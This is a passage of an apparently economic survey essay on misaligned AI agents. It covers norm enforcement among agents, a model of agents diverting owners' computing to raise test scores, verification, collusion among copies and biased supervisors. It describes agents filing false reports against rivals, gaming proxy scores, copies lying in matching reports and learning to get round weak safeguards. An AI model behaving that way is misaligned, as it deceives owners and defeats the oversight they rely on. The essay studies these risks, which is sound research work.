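*In Search of Machine Normativity* criticizes such simulations more broadly, arguing that the experimenter supplies both the structure of the world and the agents' goals. Chassang's prompts, for example, explained that investment wins farms. The results show how agents handle a conflict between growth and sharing when the experimenter describes it to them, but an agent that buys supplies for a real firm may not see its work as involving that conflict.

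### Fake constitutions and farms that need no partner

Enforcement works in the model because agents can read their partners' constitutions and know that the partners follow them. Chassang notes that Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, but that it is harder to check whether a model applies it to every important decision. Proving that it does might also require a firm to reveal trade secrets. He suggests that agents could instead judge partners by their past actions.

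A simple extension of the model adds farms that display the full norm but keep all their beer. Partners recognise these fakes in a fraction *d* of meetings. A fake invests 1 − *d* on average, while an honest farm sends a share *s* and invests 1 − *s*, so fakes spread unless *d* is greater than *s*. If the norm is to send half, partners have to catch fakes in more than half of meetings, but if it is to send a tenth, slightly more than a tenth is enough.

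Chassang's equations also treat sharing as all or nothing, which makes violations easy to recognise. The written constitutions were less strict, so a farm that promised 40% passed every enforcer's test and could invest 60% of its beer, a fifth more than a neighbour that sent the full 50%. Selection would favour such farms even if nobody broke the trading rules. Ely and Szentes's machines exploit the same kind of gap when they make slightly more than one copy of themselves.

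Letting agents read one another's code does not by itself give cooperative agents an advantage. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies language-model agents that write programs which can read each other's code. The population started with equal numbers of cooperative agents, deceptive agents and payoff maximisers. In one of the games, the payoff maximisers came to dominate from almost any starting mix.

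The norm also depends on farms needing one another. A farm that grew both barley and hops could ignore every refusal. If working alone reduced its output by a fraction smaller than *s*, it would still outgrow the farms that share. Chassang accepts that his approach cannot work if production becomes heavily concentrated and integrated. He thinks a few companies could supply most language models without this happening, since many separate agents with different principles could run on the same model. But a flaw in that model could make all of them misread the norm at once.

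### When misaligned agents use the enforcement system

A farm that refuses to trade with a rival also harms itself, because neither farm then makes beer. Other penalties are easier to abuse. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report one another for breaking rules in three simulated settings, where they marketed products, ran rival chatbots or fished from a shared lake. Half of the agents were misaligned. In one version, they had become misaligned through training on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the settings.

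These agents broke the rules and filed false reports against competitors, though nobody had trained them to do so. In the marketing and chatbot settings, when any report led to removal, well-behaved agents were removed nearly as fast as misaligned ones. In the fishing setting, the agents with this training mostly reported accurately. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was also strategic, because a neighbour that overfished depleted the stock for everyone.

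The most robust of their remedies gives each agent a reputation that determines how much its reports count. An agent with *v* accurate and *f* false reports has the reputation

(2 + *v*) / [3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)]

where *k* sets how heavily false reports weigh. Everyone starts at 0.67. With *k* = 3, an agent with three reports of each kind falls to 0.21. If every report counted equally, it would still have 0.56 and could hide false reports among accurate ones. This system came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of misaligned agent. It relies on another language model to check the reports, which a capable agent might learn to fool.

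Agents may also leave enforcement to others, unlike Chassang's theoretical farms, which apply their rules mechanically. In the public goods game of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), an agent could spend one token to take three from a free-rider, but it was better off if others paid instead. Models trained to reason at length tended to free-ride themselves. If this carries over to trade, more capable agents could be worse at enforcing a norm at their own expense.

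### Owners who can write only the first principles

Chassang treats humans as a single group, and it does not matter which of them drinks the beer. But the investor with the $100 million company wants the output to reach her. Few companies give up money to protect their suppliers' shareholders, yet her agents would have to turn down a cheap supplier, at her expense, because the supplier's agents were failing their own owner.

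Adopting the full norm alone would also slow an owner's growth. Suppose a tenth of all farms follow it and the rest are selfish. A norm enforcer completes one trade in ten and invests half of the beer, which gives it 0.05 on average, compared with 0.9 for a selfish farm. A pragmatic principle doesn't slow her growth until enough other owners have adopted it, so owners could adopt it one by one without an agreement. In its theoretical form, though, it also brings her no benefit while she waits. Owners do much better if they start with a large majority, which could happen if a few developers wrote similar principles into most agents.

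Owners could also search for good principles before deploying any agents. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) uses automated optimisation to search for constitutions, or sets of rules, that keep a society of language-model agents stable under competition. Chassang considers a brute-force search too slow and too sensitive to the wording of prompts, and instead uses the theory to pick candidates. The two methods could be combined by testing those candidates in simulated societies.

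How fast the principles drift depends partly on design. Chassang chose high rates of closure and rewriting to make the simulations cheaper, so 100 rounds do not correspond to any particular number of years. His agents also stored their principles and their notes about seeds in the same ten slots, so useful facts could displace commitments to humans. Storing the principles separately and forbidding the agent to edit them would probably slow the drift, but memory can change behaviour even when the principles stay the same. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that agents became less safe as they accumulated experience, in some cases abruptly after a particular incident. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) found that agents that started out aligned drifted from their training as they learned which deviations were rewarded, and that deviant behaviour spread from one agent to another.

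Some of Chassang's advice assumes that people keep more control than they do in his model. Like Szathmáry's institute, he draws an analogy with antibiotic resistance. Doses too weak to kill bacteria breed resistance, and agents that repeatedly meet weak safeguards may likewise learn to get around them and pass on the method. He therefore recommends containing misaligned agents quickly and keeping some advanced models out of general use, so that the agents these models may one day have to monitor cannot adapt to them in advance. He would also train agents to recognise misbehaviour in others, preserve the evidence and explain it to humans. An owner could act on such a report only if she had kept the power to replace her agents.

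## How market prices restrain misaligned AI agents

Chassang's farms restrain one another by refusing to trade, which works only if enough of them follow the same norm. Pinter asks whether ordinary prices can restrain misaligned agents that follow no norm. In his model, diversion costs an agent some profit, and the cost rises as more agents divert. But diversion also makes a disaster more likely, and an agent that expects its firm to lose its profits in a disaster has less reason to earn them.

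### What the agent gains and gives up

In the simplest version, many identical firms make one product from labour and computing. Each owner gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent uses some of it for the firm's work and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task that raises a "proxy score", such as its result on a performance test. The owner then hires workers to go with the computing left for the firm's work. She cannot undo the agent's choice, so she has formal but not real authority over the computers.

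The agent values both the firm's profit and the proxy score. If it puts *a* units of capacity to useful work and diverts *b*, it chooses *b* to maximise

*m* × Π(*a*) + ψ × ln(1 + *b*/*b*₀)

Here Π(*a*) is the firm's profit, *m* is the fraction of profit that the firm can expect to keep after allowing for disasters, and ψ is the weight on the proxy score. The score rises more slowly as diversion grows: another unit of diversion adds half as much to it at *b* = *b*₀ as at *b* = 0. An agent that diverts anything stops when the last unit adds as much to the score as it costs in expected profit:

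*m* × Π′(*a*) = ψ/(*b*₀ + *b*)

where Π′(*a*) is the extra profit from one more unit of useful computing.

In Pinter's main example, each firm has one unit of capacity and produces one unit of output if its agent diverts nothing. The weight ψ is 0.023 and *b*₀ is 0.1, so diversion at first adds to the score at a rate of 0.23. Once wages have adjusted, useful computing adds to profit at a rate of 0.2/*a*^0.8, which is 0.20 if the agents divert nothing. If disasters were impossible, the agents would divert 1.4% of capacity, at which point both rates are about 0.202.

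### How diversion makes useful work pay better

If every agent halves its useful computing, workers produce less, so firms want fewer of them at the old wage. Because the number of workers is fixed, the wage falls until firms will employ everyone again. In the example, output and wages both fall by 13%, but the profit from another unit of useful computing rises by 74%. Each agent therefore has a stronger reason to return capacity to useful work, an effect Pinter calls price discipline.

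Wages contribute less to this restraint than its name suggests. If a firm's useful computing halved and wages stayed the same, diminishing returns would raise the profit from another unit of computing by 59%. The fall in wages raises that profit by only another tenth. Wages matter more once diversion is widespread. When the risk of a disaster rises slightly, the fall in wages reduces agents' additional diversion by less than 2% if they are diverting 3% of capacity, and by 14% if they are diverting 87%.

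The agent also has to know its firm's earnings and the price of labour, as Pinter assumes. A coding agent that sees only its own test results could not respond to a change in wages.

In one sense, price discipline weakens as machines replace workers. In a version of the model with constant returns to scale, halving useful computing raises the return to the remaining computing by 46% when labour receives 55% of income, but by only 7% when labour receives 10%. If labour's share fell to zero, the return would not rise, so the fully automated economy that Trammell and Patel expect would have no price discipline of this kind.

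But automation also lets computing do more tasks, which raises the return to useful work from the start. Pinter gives an example in which labour's share of income falls from 65% to 55% while computing capacity stays the same. Output rises by 5%, wages fall by 11%, and diversion falls from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6%. If firms responded by installing more computers, diversion might rise again.

### How the risk of a disaster encourages diversion

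An agent's unauthorised actions may damage systems that other firms also use. Pinter represents this by a common loss, an event that destroys part of every firm's output. Its probability depends on *X*, the average fraction of capacity that agents divert. In the main example, the probability is

*q* = 1 − exp(−5*X*)

and the loss destroys 99% of output, so *m* = 1 − 0.99*q*.

The loss reduces profits but not proxy scores, because an agent that has passed a test keeps the credit even if its firm later loses everything. Each agent therefore has less to gain from useful work when other agents divert more. Its best choice depends on what it expects the others to do, and three expectations come true if all agents share them.

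| Capacity diverted | Chance of the common loss | Output before any loss | Average output left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 35% | 83% | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 87% | 99% | 0.66 | 0.01 |

The agents have the same goal in every row. In the last row, useful computing is so scarce that another unit would add about 1.05 to profit, five times as much as when nobody diverts. But the firm expects to keep only about 2% of it, so the unit is worth about 0.024 to the agent, no more than it would add to the proxy score.

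The middle equilibrium is fragile. If agents initially expect slightly less than 35% diversion and keep revising their expectations to match what they see, diversion falls to 3%. If they initially expect slightly more, it rises to 87%. Pinter offers this only as an illustration, since the model does not specify how an economy moves from one equilibrium to another.

The three equilibria depend on the disaster being extreme. If the common loss destroyed half of output instead of 99%, the example would have a single equilibrium with 1.9% diversion. They also depend on the disaster leaving the proxy score intact. If the score fell in the same proportion as profits, agents would divert 1.4% regardless of how much they expected others to divert, though people would still face a 6.6% chance of the loss. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether an AI system expects a catastrophe to affect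 the things it values.

### A misaligned agent that behaves well

An agent may care about the proxy score and still divert nothing. If no other agent diverts, an agent that puts weight ψ on the score gains ψ/*b*₀ from the first unit it diverts and loses 0.2 in profit. With *b*₀ at 0.1, diverting nothing is therefore an equilibrium if ψ is at most 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.020. An agent with a weight of 0.018 would gain 0.18 from the first unit and lose 0.20, so it would not divert any of the owner's computers.

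The same agent would divert if it expected enough others to do so. With a weight of 0.018, the example also has equilibria at about 55% and 79% diversion. At 79%, useful work earns 0.69 per unit, but the firm expects to keep only 3% of that. The agent therefore weighs about 0.02 in profit against about 0.02 in score, and it stops diverting only because little useful capacity remains.

An owner therefore cannot conclude from her agent's good behaviour that it shares her goals, or assume that slightly worse agents would behave only slightly worse. If the weight is below about 0.0167, the only equilibrium is one in which agents divert nothing. Above about 0.0272, only a high-diversion equilibrium remains. As the weight crosses that upper threshold, diversion can jump from as little as 15% of capacity to about 90%.

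### Why owners may install too much capacity

To study investment, Pinter lets owners decide how much capacity to install before the agents divide it. Each owner foresees what her own agent will do but treats wages and the risk of the common loss as beyond her control.

In his numerical example, a common loss destroys half of output, and each owner installs one unit of capacity. In units of welfare, the last bit of capacity costs 0.200 and brings its owner 0.200, but it is worth only 0.141 to people as a whole. They would be best off if each owner installed 0.86 units, 14% less.

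About three quarters of the gap between 0.200 and 0.141 comes from the direct increase in risk, because agents divert 36% of the extra capacity. A fifth comes from wages, which rise when all firms expand. Useful work then becomes less profitable than each owner had expected, so agents divert more. Workers receive what owners pay, so the higher wages are not themselves a loss. The remaining twentieth comes from agents diverting more when they expect a disaster.

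The part of the gap due to wages disappears if owners hire workers before the agents allocate the computers, because each owner then takes into account that a larger workforce makes useful computing more valuable to her agent. The parts due to risk remain, and owners still install too much.

A disaster can also restrain agents for a while by leaving less money to invest. In a version of the model with repeated investment, a common loss that destroys 20% of income lowers capacity in the next period by 20%. Useful computing becomes scarcer, so agents divert 7.5% of capacity instead of 10%, and the chance of another loss falls from 4.9% to 3.0%. Both figures rise again as people rebuild capacity.

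### Why owners may install too little in one sector

With two sectors, the market can err in the other direction. Suppose consumers buy a product made from software and devices. Software agents divert 61% of their capacity, while device agents divert only 0.25% because they soon run out of attractive ways to raise their scores.

If device firms install more computers, they make more devices, and software becomes scarcer and more expensive. Useful work in the software sector then pays better, so agents there divert less. In Pinter's example, each extra unit of device capacity reduces total diversion by about 0.02 units. The owners of device firms do not receive the benefit from the extra software, so they install too few computers.

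Software firms still install too much. An extra unit increases total diversion by 0.63 units and makes people worse off. More generally, Pinter proves that if risk feedback is not too strong, there is always at least one sector where expansion would not reduce total diversion. The example therefore supports moving investment between sectors, not increasing it everywhere.

A government that taxed computing capacity would have to know which sector was which. With a charge equal to a tenth of the average cost of installing another unit, the effects on welfare are equivalent to these changes in consumption:

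| Sector that pays the charge | Change in consumption |
|---|---|
| Software | +0.078% |
| Devices | −0.032% |
| Both | +0.047% |

These effects are tiny, and their direction depends on conditions that a regulator would struggle to measure. Pinter tried 27 combinations of weights on the proxy scores. More device capacity improved welfare in 25 of them but reduced total diversion in only 14. In the other 11 cases where welfare improved, the extra production was worth more than the added risk.

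The result is more sensitive to how quickly device agents run out of ways to raise their scores. When the scale of diversion in the device sector is 300 times as large, with the same initial reward, more device capacity makes people worse off. The reduction in total diversion also disappears if buyers can easily replace software with devices, because a shortage of software then raises its price too little.

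### Paying for verification

Owners might instead pay to check their agents. Hidden tests, for instance, would make it harder for a software agent to get credit for code that only appears to work. Pinter models such checking as a payment that reduces ψ, the weight on the proxy score.

Verification reduces diversion, but owners may buy too much of it because each calculates the benefit at the current wage. If all of them verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and cancels part of the improvement. If owners face no common risk, the last dollar each spends on verification is therefore worth less than a dollar to people as a whole.

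When diversion can cause a disaster, verification has a further benefit that individual owners ignore. In Pinter's numerical example, this benefit is about four times as large as the loss through wages, so additional verification helps, though it would not if the risk were small enough.

Spending slightly less on computers and slightly more on verification is a more dependable improvement. If the risk of disaster stayed constant, better control would make up for the lost capacity, so useful output would stay the same while agents diverted less. Less diversion then lowers the risk, which encourages more useful work. Pinter shows that a small shift of this kind from what owners would choose for themselves makes people better off in both the one-sector and the two-sector economy, provided that risk feedback is not too strong.

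### One controller for many firms

Each agent in the basic model is too small to affect wages or risk, but a single provider that directs the agents of many firms would have to consider both. Diversion lowers the wages that the provider's clients pay, which strengthens its incentive to divert, but it also endangers all of those clients' profits, which weakens that incentive.

Suppose that several controllers each serve a fraction α of firms. The condition for each controller's choice becomes

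ψ/(*b*₀ + *b*) = *m* × (γ*Y*/*a*) × [1 − ℓα + α(1 − ℓ)*ea*/γ]

where *Y* is output, ℓ is labour's share of it, γ measures how strongly output responds to useful computing, and *e* is the proportional fall in *m* for each unit of diversion. The term with the minus sign represents the savings on wages, and the last term represents the danger to clients' profits.

The table applies this condition to an example in which ψ is 0.12, labour's share is 40% and a common loss destroys half of output. In the second row, the probability of the loss is 1 − exp(−*X*).

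| | Many independent agents | One controller for all firms |
|---|---|---|
| No common loss possible | 33% diverted | 49% diverted |
| Diversion increases the risk | 38% diverted | 24% diverted |

Concentration therefore harms owners when diversion is only wasteful, but can protect them when diversion is dangerous. In the earlier example with three equilibria, a single controller would divert nothing, because it would have no other controllers' behavior to predict and diverting even a little would put almost all of its clients' profits at risk.

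The controller still protects everyone's interests poorly. It takes into account its clients' profits but not the wages of their workers, who also lose when output is destroyed, and it continues to value the proxy score for its own sake.

### Parameter values from AI models

How much agents divert in the model depends on numbers that nobody has measured. As an exploratory exercise, Pinter asked four language models, one each from the GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini families, for three sets of estimates each about a hypothetical British economy with 10,000 identical software firms. Each set covered how much capacity agents would divert if no common loss were possible, how likely such a loss would be if agents diverted 10%, and how much income would survive it.

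In the central answers, diversion without common risk is between 1% and 6.5%. The chance of a common loss at 10% diversion is between 0.5% and 2.5%, and 80% to 90% of income would survive such a loss. With these values, the model has one equilibrium in each of the twelve cases, with diversion between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity and a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss.

This is very weak evidence about actual AI agents. The low diversion comes mostly from the language models' own estimates, which the calculation raised by at most 0.13 percentage points. Some of the models interpreted diversion as cheating on tests within a firm, and others as interference with shared systems. Pinter could not verify the exact model versions or settings. The twelve answers came from four models, so they are far from twelve independent opinions, and all of them are AI systems' judgments about how AI systems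 would behave.

The less favourable answers varied widely. Two of the 36 scenarios that respondents also proposed imply a common loss, with probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter then chose values from within the ranges in one response, in a combination no respondent had suggested, and found equilibria at zero, 8.5% and 28% diversion. The exercise shows which numbers would matter, but finding them would require data on what agents do with their computing capacity.

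### Why should the agent care about profit?

Market prices restrain an agent only if it gives profit some weight. An agent that valued only the proxy score would divert all its capacity, however profitable useful work became. The restraint weakens gradually as ψ rises and profit matters less. In the main example without disasters, agents divert 28% of capacity when ψ is 0.1, 87% when it is 1, and 99% when it is 10.

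Pinter suggests that an agent might value profit because the firm's revenue pays for the agent's computing. If so, the owner can strengthen price discipline by tying the agent's budget to revenue, but she loses that discipline if the agent has a guaranteed budget or another source of computing.

Legros and Newman's *A Price Theory of Vertical and Lateral Integration (Revised Version)* models a similar dependence in human managers. Two managers can merge their businesses under a common boss, which increases output but forces each to work in a way he finds inconvenient. They merge for the extra revenue only if the product price is high enough. This is the closest forerunner of Pinter's mechanism. But if the managers receive only part of the revenue, they may stay separate even when a merger would do more good than harm. An AI agent receives none of the revenue unless someone arranges for it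 to matter to the agent.

Economic models disagree about whether competition restrains managers. In Hart's (1983) *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme*, when costs fall across an industry, profit-maximising firms expand and the product's price falls, which leaves managers at other firms less room to pursue their own aims. Scharfstein's (1988) *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack* showed that competition may instead worsen the incentive problem, and attributed the difference to the models' assumptions about what managers want.

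Pinter's agent weighs profit against a score, so a lower product price makes useful work less rewarding and the agent diverts more. The same fall in price leaves Hart's manager less room for slack. An owner who does not know what her agent values therefore cannot tell whether a fall in prices will restrain it.

### Would the agent's goal stay the same?

Ely and Szentes, like Chassang, let selection change agents' goals, whereas Pinter keeps them fixed. Prices can discourage an agent from acting on a bad goal without removing the goal.

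Owners might remove this diversion by replacing unprofitable agents, but profits are a weak signal of it. In the equilibrium with 3% diversion, a firm earns only about 1% less before any disaster than it would with a perfectly faithful agent, and ordinary variation in profits could easily hide this difference. Yet together, such agents create a 14% chance that almost all output disappears.

Selection could also make the goal worse, because developers who keep the versions that score best on tests may favour agents with a larger ψ. In the example, an increase from 0.023 to 0.028 would eliminate the low-diversion equilibrium, and agents would then divert about nine tenths of capacity. Owners would have little warning, because price discipline would keep diversion low until shortly before that point.

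### Could owners change the reward?

An owner in the basic model knows her agent's goal but cannot change it. This assumption matters a great deal because the agent's choice depends only on the relative weights of profit and the proxy score. If every owner in the main example raised her agent's weight on profit by 40%, the effect would be the same as reducing ψ from 0.023 to 0.0164, and the only equilibrium would have no diversion.

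An owner acting alone has a much harder task if the economy is already in the bad equilibrium. When other agents divert 87% of capacity, her firm's expected share of its earnings is so small that she would have to make her agent care nearly 40 times as much about profit before it diverted no capacity.

Paying a human manager such incentives would be expensive, but a reward in training is just a number. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) therefore studies what a designer can achieve with rewards that may cost nothing and have no upper limit. The designer does not know what the agents want or what they can do.

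In most of the examples, the right action depends on the circumstances, and each agent's preferred action differs from it by some bias. Suppose the right action is 10 and the agent's bias is 3, so it prefers 13. If its loss is the square of the distance between its action and 13, a penalty of 6 per unit of action brings its choice back to 10. But if its bias is actually 5, it prefers 15 and the same penalty only brings it down to 12, so the designer needs to learn the bias before she can correct it.

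One solution is to make each agent's reward depend on what another agent does. Bergemann and colleagues find that if the designer knows enough about how the possible biases are related, she can use such rewards to reveal the biases and get the agents to act almost exactly as she wants. Another solution is to test agents before deciding what to let them do. An agent can hide its ability on a test but cannot perform beyond it. If more capable agents are less biased, the designer does as well as if she knew each agent's ability and bias. If more capable agents are more biased, she learns nothing useful from testing, and in this example she should give all agents the same permissions.

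These results weaken Pinter's assumption but do not refute it. They require an agent to respond to a reward as the designer intends, but ψ exists because training left the agent with some other aim. A new reward for profit could fail in the same way if the agent learned to make profits look larger than they were. Pinter's assumption is also more realistic for capital owners who rent an agent from a developer, because they can set its budget and permissions but usually cannot retrain it.

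## When competition helps owners and when it helps agents

An owner who rents her agents and cannot retrain them can still hire different ones. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson thought competition might limit the rents that AI agents earn, because an AI system is easy to copy. In Ely and Szentes's economy, competition leaves the owners with nothing to consume. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different kinds of competition. Carlier and Davidson had in mind agents that bid for an owner's work, while Ely and Szentes's machines compete to make more machines. Owners also compete with one another, and may choose their agents partly based on how they expect rival firms to respond.

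### Bidding for an owner's work

Since an agent that accepts too little pay will shirk, bidders have to compete by being easier to check. In the earlier example, an agent whose shirking would succeed 40% of the time earned a rent of 10. Suppose a rival lets the owner inspect its logs, so that shirking would succeed only 20% of the time. The rival's rent is 3.3, and the owner's average payment falls from 20 to 13.3, so she hires the rival. A third bidder might offer her even better access.

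In *The (ir)resistible rise of agency rents*, the economists Biais and Landier considered an auction of this kind, in which the principal picks whichever of several otherwise identical agents has the smallest incentive problem. A later version of the paper, *Endogenous agency problems and the dynamics of rents* (2018), shows how the auction can break down even when there are more than enough agents.

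In their model, managers work for two periods and decide at the start how complex a task to specialise in. A more complex task may produce more, but it is harder to check, so the manager earns a larger rent. Each investor meets one young manager, sees his speciality, and pays a small cost if she wants to look for another. A manager can therefore choose a slightly more complex speciality than his contemporaries without losing the job, because replacing him would cost the investor more than she would gain. Every manager has the same incentive, so competition among them does not limit complexity.

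Older managers with simpler specialities still offer some competition. But an investor can motivate a young manager cheaply by promising him a reward next period that he will forfeit if he fails now, and an older manager has no next period. Young managers can therefore be somewhat harder to check than older ones and still get hired, and the next generation can be somewhat harder to check than they are.

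Suppose a manager produces 2 per period, an investor acting alone produces 1, and everyone values next period's income half as much as this period's. The first generation has the complexity level best for investors, which gives each manager a rent of 0.2. If the search cost is negligible but not zero, and further complexity adds nothing to output, the formulas give these present values.

| Generation | Manager's rent | Investor's income |
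|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

By generation 3, investors do no better than they would without managers. If searching were completely free, there would also be an equilibrium in which investors compare every manager and complexity stays at the level they prefer.

Biais and Landier report that between 2010 and 2016, US pay grew faster in industries where their measures of complexity rose more, though they do not claim that complexity caused the increase.

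Owners of capital can probably shop around for AI more easily than for fund managers, since they can give a hundred systems the same test in an afternoon. Investors in the model cannot see a manager's speciality until they meet him, but public test results would let an owner go straight to the AI system that was easiest to check. That would restore much of the competition, unless the systems could fake the results.

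### Bidders that share a goal

Similarity makes competition between people stronger. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, note that if many managers have similar outside opportunities, bidding leaves the winning manager with no more than he could earn elsewhere. Copies of an AI system may be too similar for bidding to have this effect.

The owner gains nothing by choosing among copies that are all equally hard to check. The copies may also have no reason to underbid one another. Suppose ten copies are bidding, and each wants spare computing time for itself. A copy that offers better access and accepts a rent of 3.3 is better off than one that loses the job, so they compete as people would. Now suppose that all ten want the computing time to go to the same project and do not care which of them obtains it. If a copy lowers its rent from 10 to 3.3, the project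 simply loses 6.7. All ten will hold out for 10 without a secret agreement, because each already knows what the others want.

One outside bidder with a different goal would be enough to make copies of the same AI system compete. An owner choosing between two unrelated systems may therefore get better terms than one choosing among a thousand copies.

### Advisers with different biases

Differences between misaligned systems can help their users. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system's payoff is higher if the patient recovers, but also if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Each company's sales come at its rivals' expense, so the biases cancel out and the average of the systems' payoffs equals the doctor's.

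Suppose there are two such systems, and they mislead the doctor enough that her results average 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. With all the facts, she would average 0.8. Either system could reveal everything it knows, which would raise the average of their two payoffs from 0.6 to 0.8. At least one system must gain from this, so that system will reveal everything. The doctor's average therefore cannot stay at 0.6 in equilibrium, even though neither system's goals match hers.

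The general condition is that some weighted average of the AI systems' utilities, plus a constant, is within ε of the user's utility for every action and outcome. The weights must not be negative. If this condition holds, the user loses at most 2ε in equilibrium compared with having one perfectly aligned adviser. She does not need to know the weights or which adviser is the most honest.

This result assumes that the user knows how each adviser will behave and draws the right conclusions from its advice. It also assumes that the advisers all have the same information and that a perfectly aligned one could lead her to the best action. Collina and colleagues relax these assumptions in two ways. If the user reports her beliefs honestly but sometimes chooses badly, she still does nearly as well as possible, provided her information overlaps suitably with the advisers'. If she tests all the advisers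 and then uses only the best, the 2ε limit holds even when no adviser could tell her everything she needs to know.

Adding copies of an agent with the same goal does not help the owner, because the average of identical utilities is the same utility. A bias common to all developers causes the same problem. If every provider earns more when the investor buys more computing, no weighting of their systems will remove the tendency to recommend buying more.

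To see how often the condition might hold, Collina and colleagues made 100 slightly different AI judges by rewording a prompt, then had them judge 1,000 moral scenarios. They did the same for films. The best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single judge on the moral scenarios and 75% lower on the films. A simple average did poorly, and on the films it was worse than the best single judge.

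The film result is more informative because people supplied the ratings that the judges tried to match. For the moral scenarios, one language model supplied both the target judgments and the AI judges' answers, so the test could not reveal a flaw shared by every version of the model. Both tests also measured average error, whereas the theorem requires the error to be small wherever it might affect the outcome.

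The main limitation for capital owners is that these systems only advise the user, who then decides what to do. An investor could rely on the result when choosing between business plans, but it does not cover agents that spend her money themselves.

### Rewards that set agents against each other

Bergemann and colleagues study agents that act, and ask whether a designer can use one agent to correct another. In the earlier example, the right action was 10 and an agent with a bias of 3 preferred 13. Suppose a second agent has a bias of −3 and so prefers 7. The designer does not know either bias, but she knows that they are exactly opposite. She wants both agents to choose 10, and penalises each by 4.5 times the square of the difference between their actions.

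| Biases of the two agents | Actions without the penalty | Actions with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and −3 | 13 and 7 | 10.3 and 9.7 |
| 3 and −1 | 13 and 9 | 11.2 and 10.8 |
| 3 and 3 | 13 and 13 | 13 and 13 |

In the first row, a heavier penalty would bring both actions as close to 10 as she liked. In the second row, the agents mostly agree with each other, but on the wrong action. Two copies with the same bias never disagree, so the penalty has no effect on them.

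The designer can handle cases like the second row if she knows how the two agents' biases are related. For example, if the second agent's bias is always minus one third of the first's, the small disagreement that remains between their actions reveals both biases, and she can adjust the rewards to correct for each. The method requires the biases to have opposite signs and to lie on a known curve. Bergemann and colleagues do not solve the case where any combination of biases is possible.

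Another of their methods asks each agent to report its type (its preferences and abilities) and scores the report by how well it predicts the other agents' reports. If agents of different types hold different beliefs about the other agents, and the designer knows those beliefs, a large enough reward based on this score makes honesty the best choice for any agent that expects the others to be honest. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which a related method recovered most of the accuracy that language models had lost when trained to deceive.

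However, lying can also be an equilibrium. Suppose two agents are always of the same type, as copies would be. If both falsely claim to be the same other type, their reports still match. If only one told the truth, it would receive a bad score.

Copies also make poor supervisors of one another. In a third example, the right action is somewhere between 0 and 1, and a capable agent overshoots it by 0.2. A weaker AI system, which knows about this bias, supervises the agent by setting its reward. An unbiased supervisor eliminates the error, but one with the same bias of 0.2 sees nothing to correct. The same is true if the supervisor can only approve or restrict actions. The designer can solve this by limiting which rewards the supervisor may choose, so that even a biased supervisor picks one that leads to the right action, but the supervisor must still know the capable agent's bias.

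### Owners who want an agent with a different goal

So far the owner has wanted an agent that acts as she would, but when she competes with other owners, she may earn more from one that acts differently.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the price exceeds the cost of a unit by 12 − *Q*, where *Q* is the total they sell. If firm 1 sells *q*₁ and firm 2 sells *q*₂, firm 1's profit is

(12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂) × *q*₁

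which is highest when *q*₁ = (12 − *q*₂)/2. The same reasoning applies to firm 2. Each firm therefore sells 4 units at a margin of 4 and earns 16.

In 1985 the economist John Vickers studied owners who give their managers a goal other than profit. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) describes his formulation, in which the manager maximises profit plus a bonus *a* for each unit sold. With an AI agent, nobody has to pay the bonus, because *a* can be a weight in the agent's objective.

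If firm 1 appoints such an agent and firm 2 continues to maximise profit, firm 1 sells (12 + *a* − *q*₂)/2. Combining this with firm 2's response gives

*q*₁ = 4 + 2*a*/3 and *q*₂ = 4 − *a*/3

Firm 2 cuts its sales because it knows that firm 1's agent will sell aggressively whatever happens. Owner 1's profit is

(4 − *a*/3) × (4 + 2*a*/3)

which is highest when *a* is 3. If both owners appoint such agents, each owner's best bonus is 3 minus a quarter of the other's, so both choose 2.4.

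| Who appoints a sales-seeking agent | Units sold by firms 1 and 2 | Margin | Profits of firms 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Owner 1 only | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Both owners | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

In the second row, owner 1's agent is misaligned because it values sales for their own sake, yet she earns 2 more than she would with a faithful agent, so her agency loss is negative. In the third row, both owners are worse off than if both had used profit-maximising agents, but an owner who switched back alone would earn even less, 10.24. Buyers gain the most, because they get 9.6 units instead of 8 at a lower price.

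Fershtman and Judd obtained a similar result with managers rewarded for revenue as well as profit. They concluded that if managers know one another's incentives, owners who care only about profit will almost never tell their managers to maximise it.

The direction of the distortion depends on how the firms compete. If they sell different products and compete on price, each owner wants an agent that keeps prices high, because the rival will then raise its prices too. Suppose each firm sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price, and production is free. Profit-maximising firms charge 4 and earn 32 each. If both owners tell their agents to act as if each unit cost about 0.55, the price rises to 4.36 and each firm earns 33.3. In this case delegation helps both owners, but buyers pay higher prices.

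### Why rivals must see the goal and believe it will last

Owner 1 earned 18 only because firm 2 cut its sales from 4 to 3. If she gave her agent the same bonus of 3 in secret, firm 2 would keep selling 4. Her agent would sell 5.5, the margin would fall to 2.5, and she would earn 13.75 instead of 16.

The owner must also be unable to withdraw the agent's bonus later. Once firm 2 has settled on 3 units, she would earn the most, 20.25, by selling 4.5 units, so she would want to withdraw the bonus. If firm 2 expected her to do so, it would not cut its sales in the first place. Fershtman and Judd therefore assume that owners seldom change managers' contracts and that managers would learn one another's incentives through repeated dealings.

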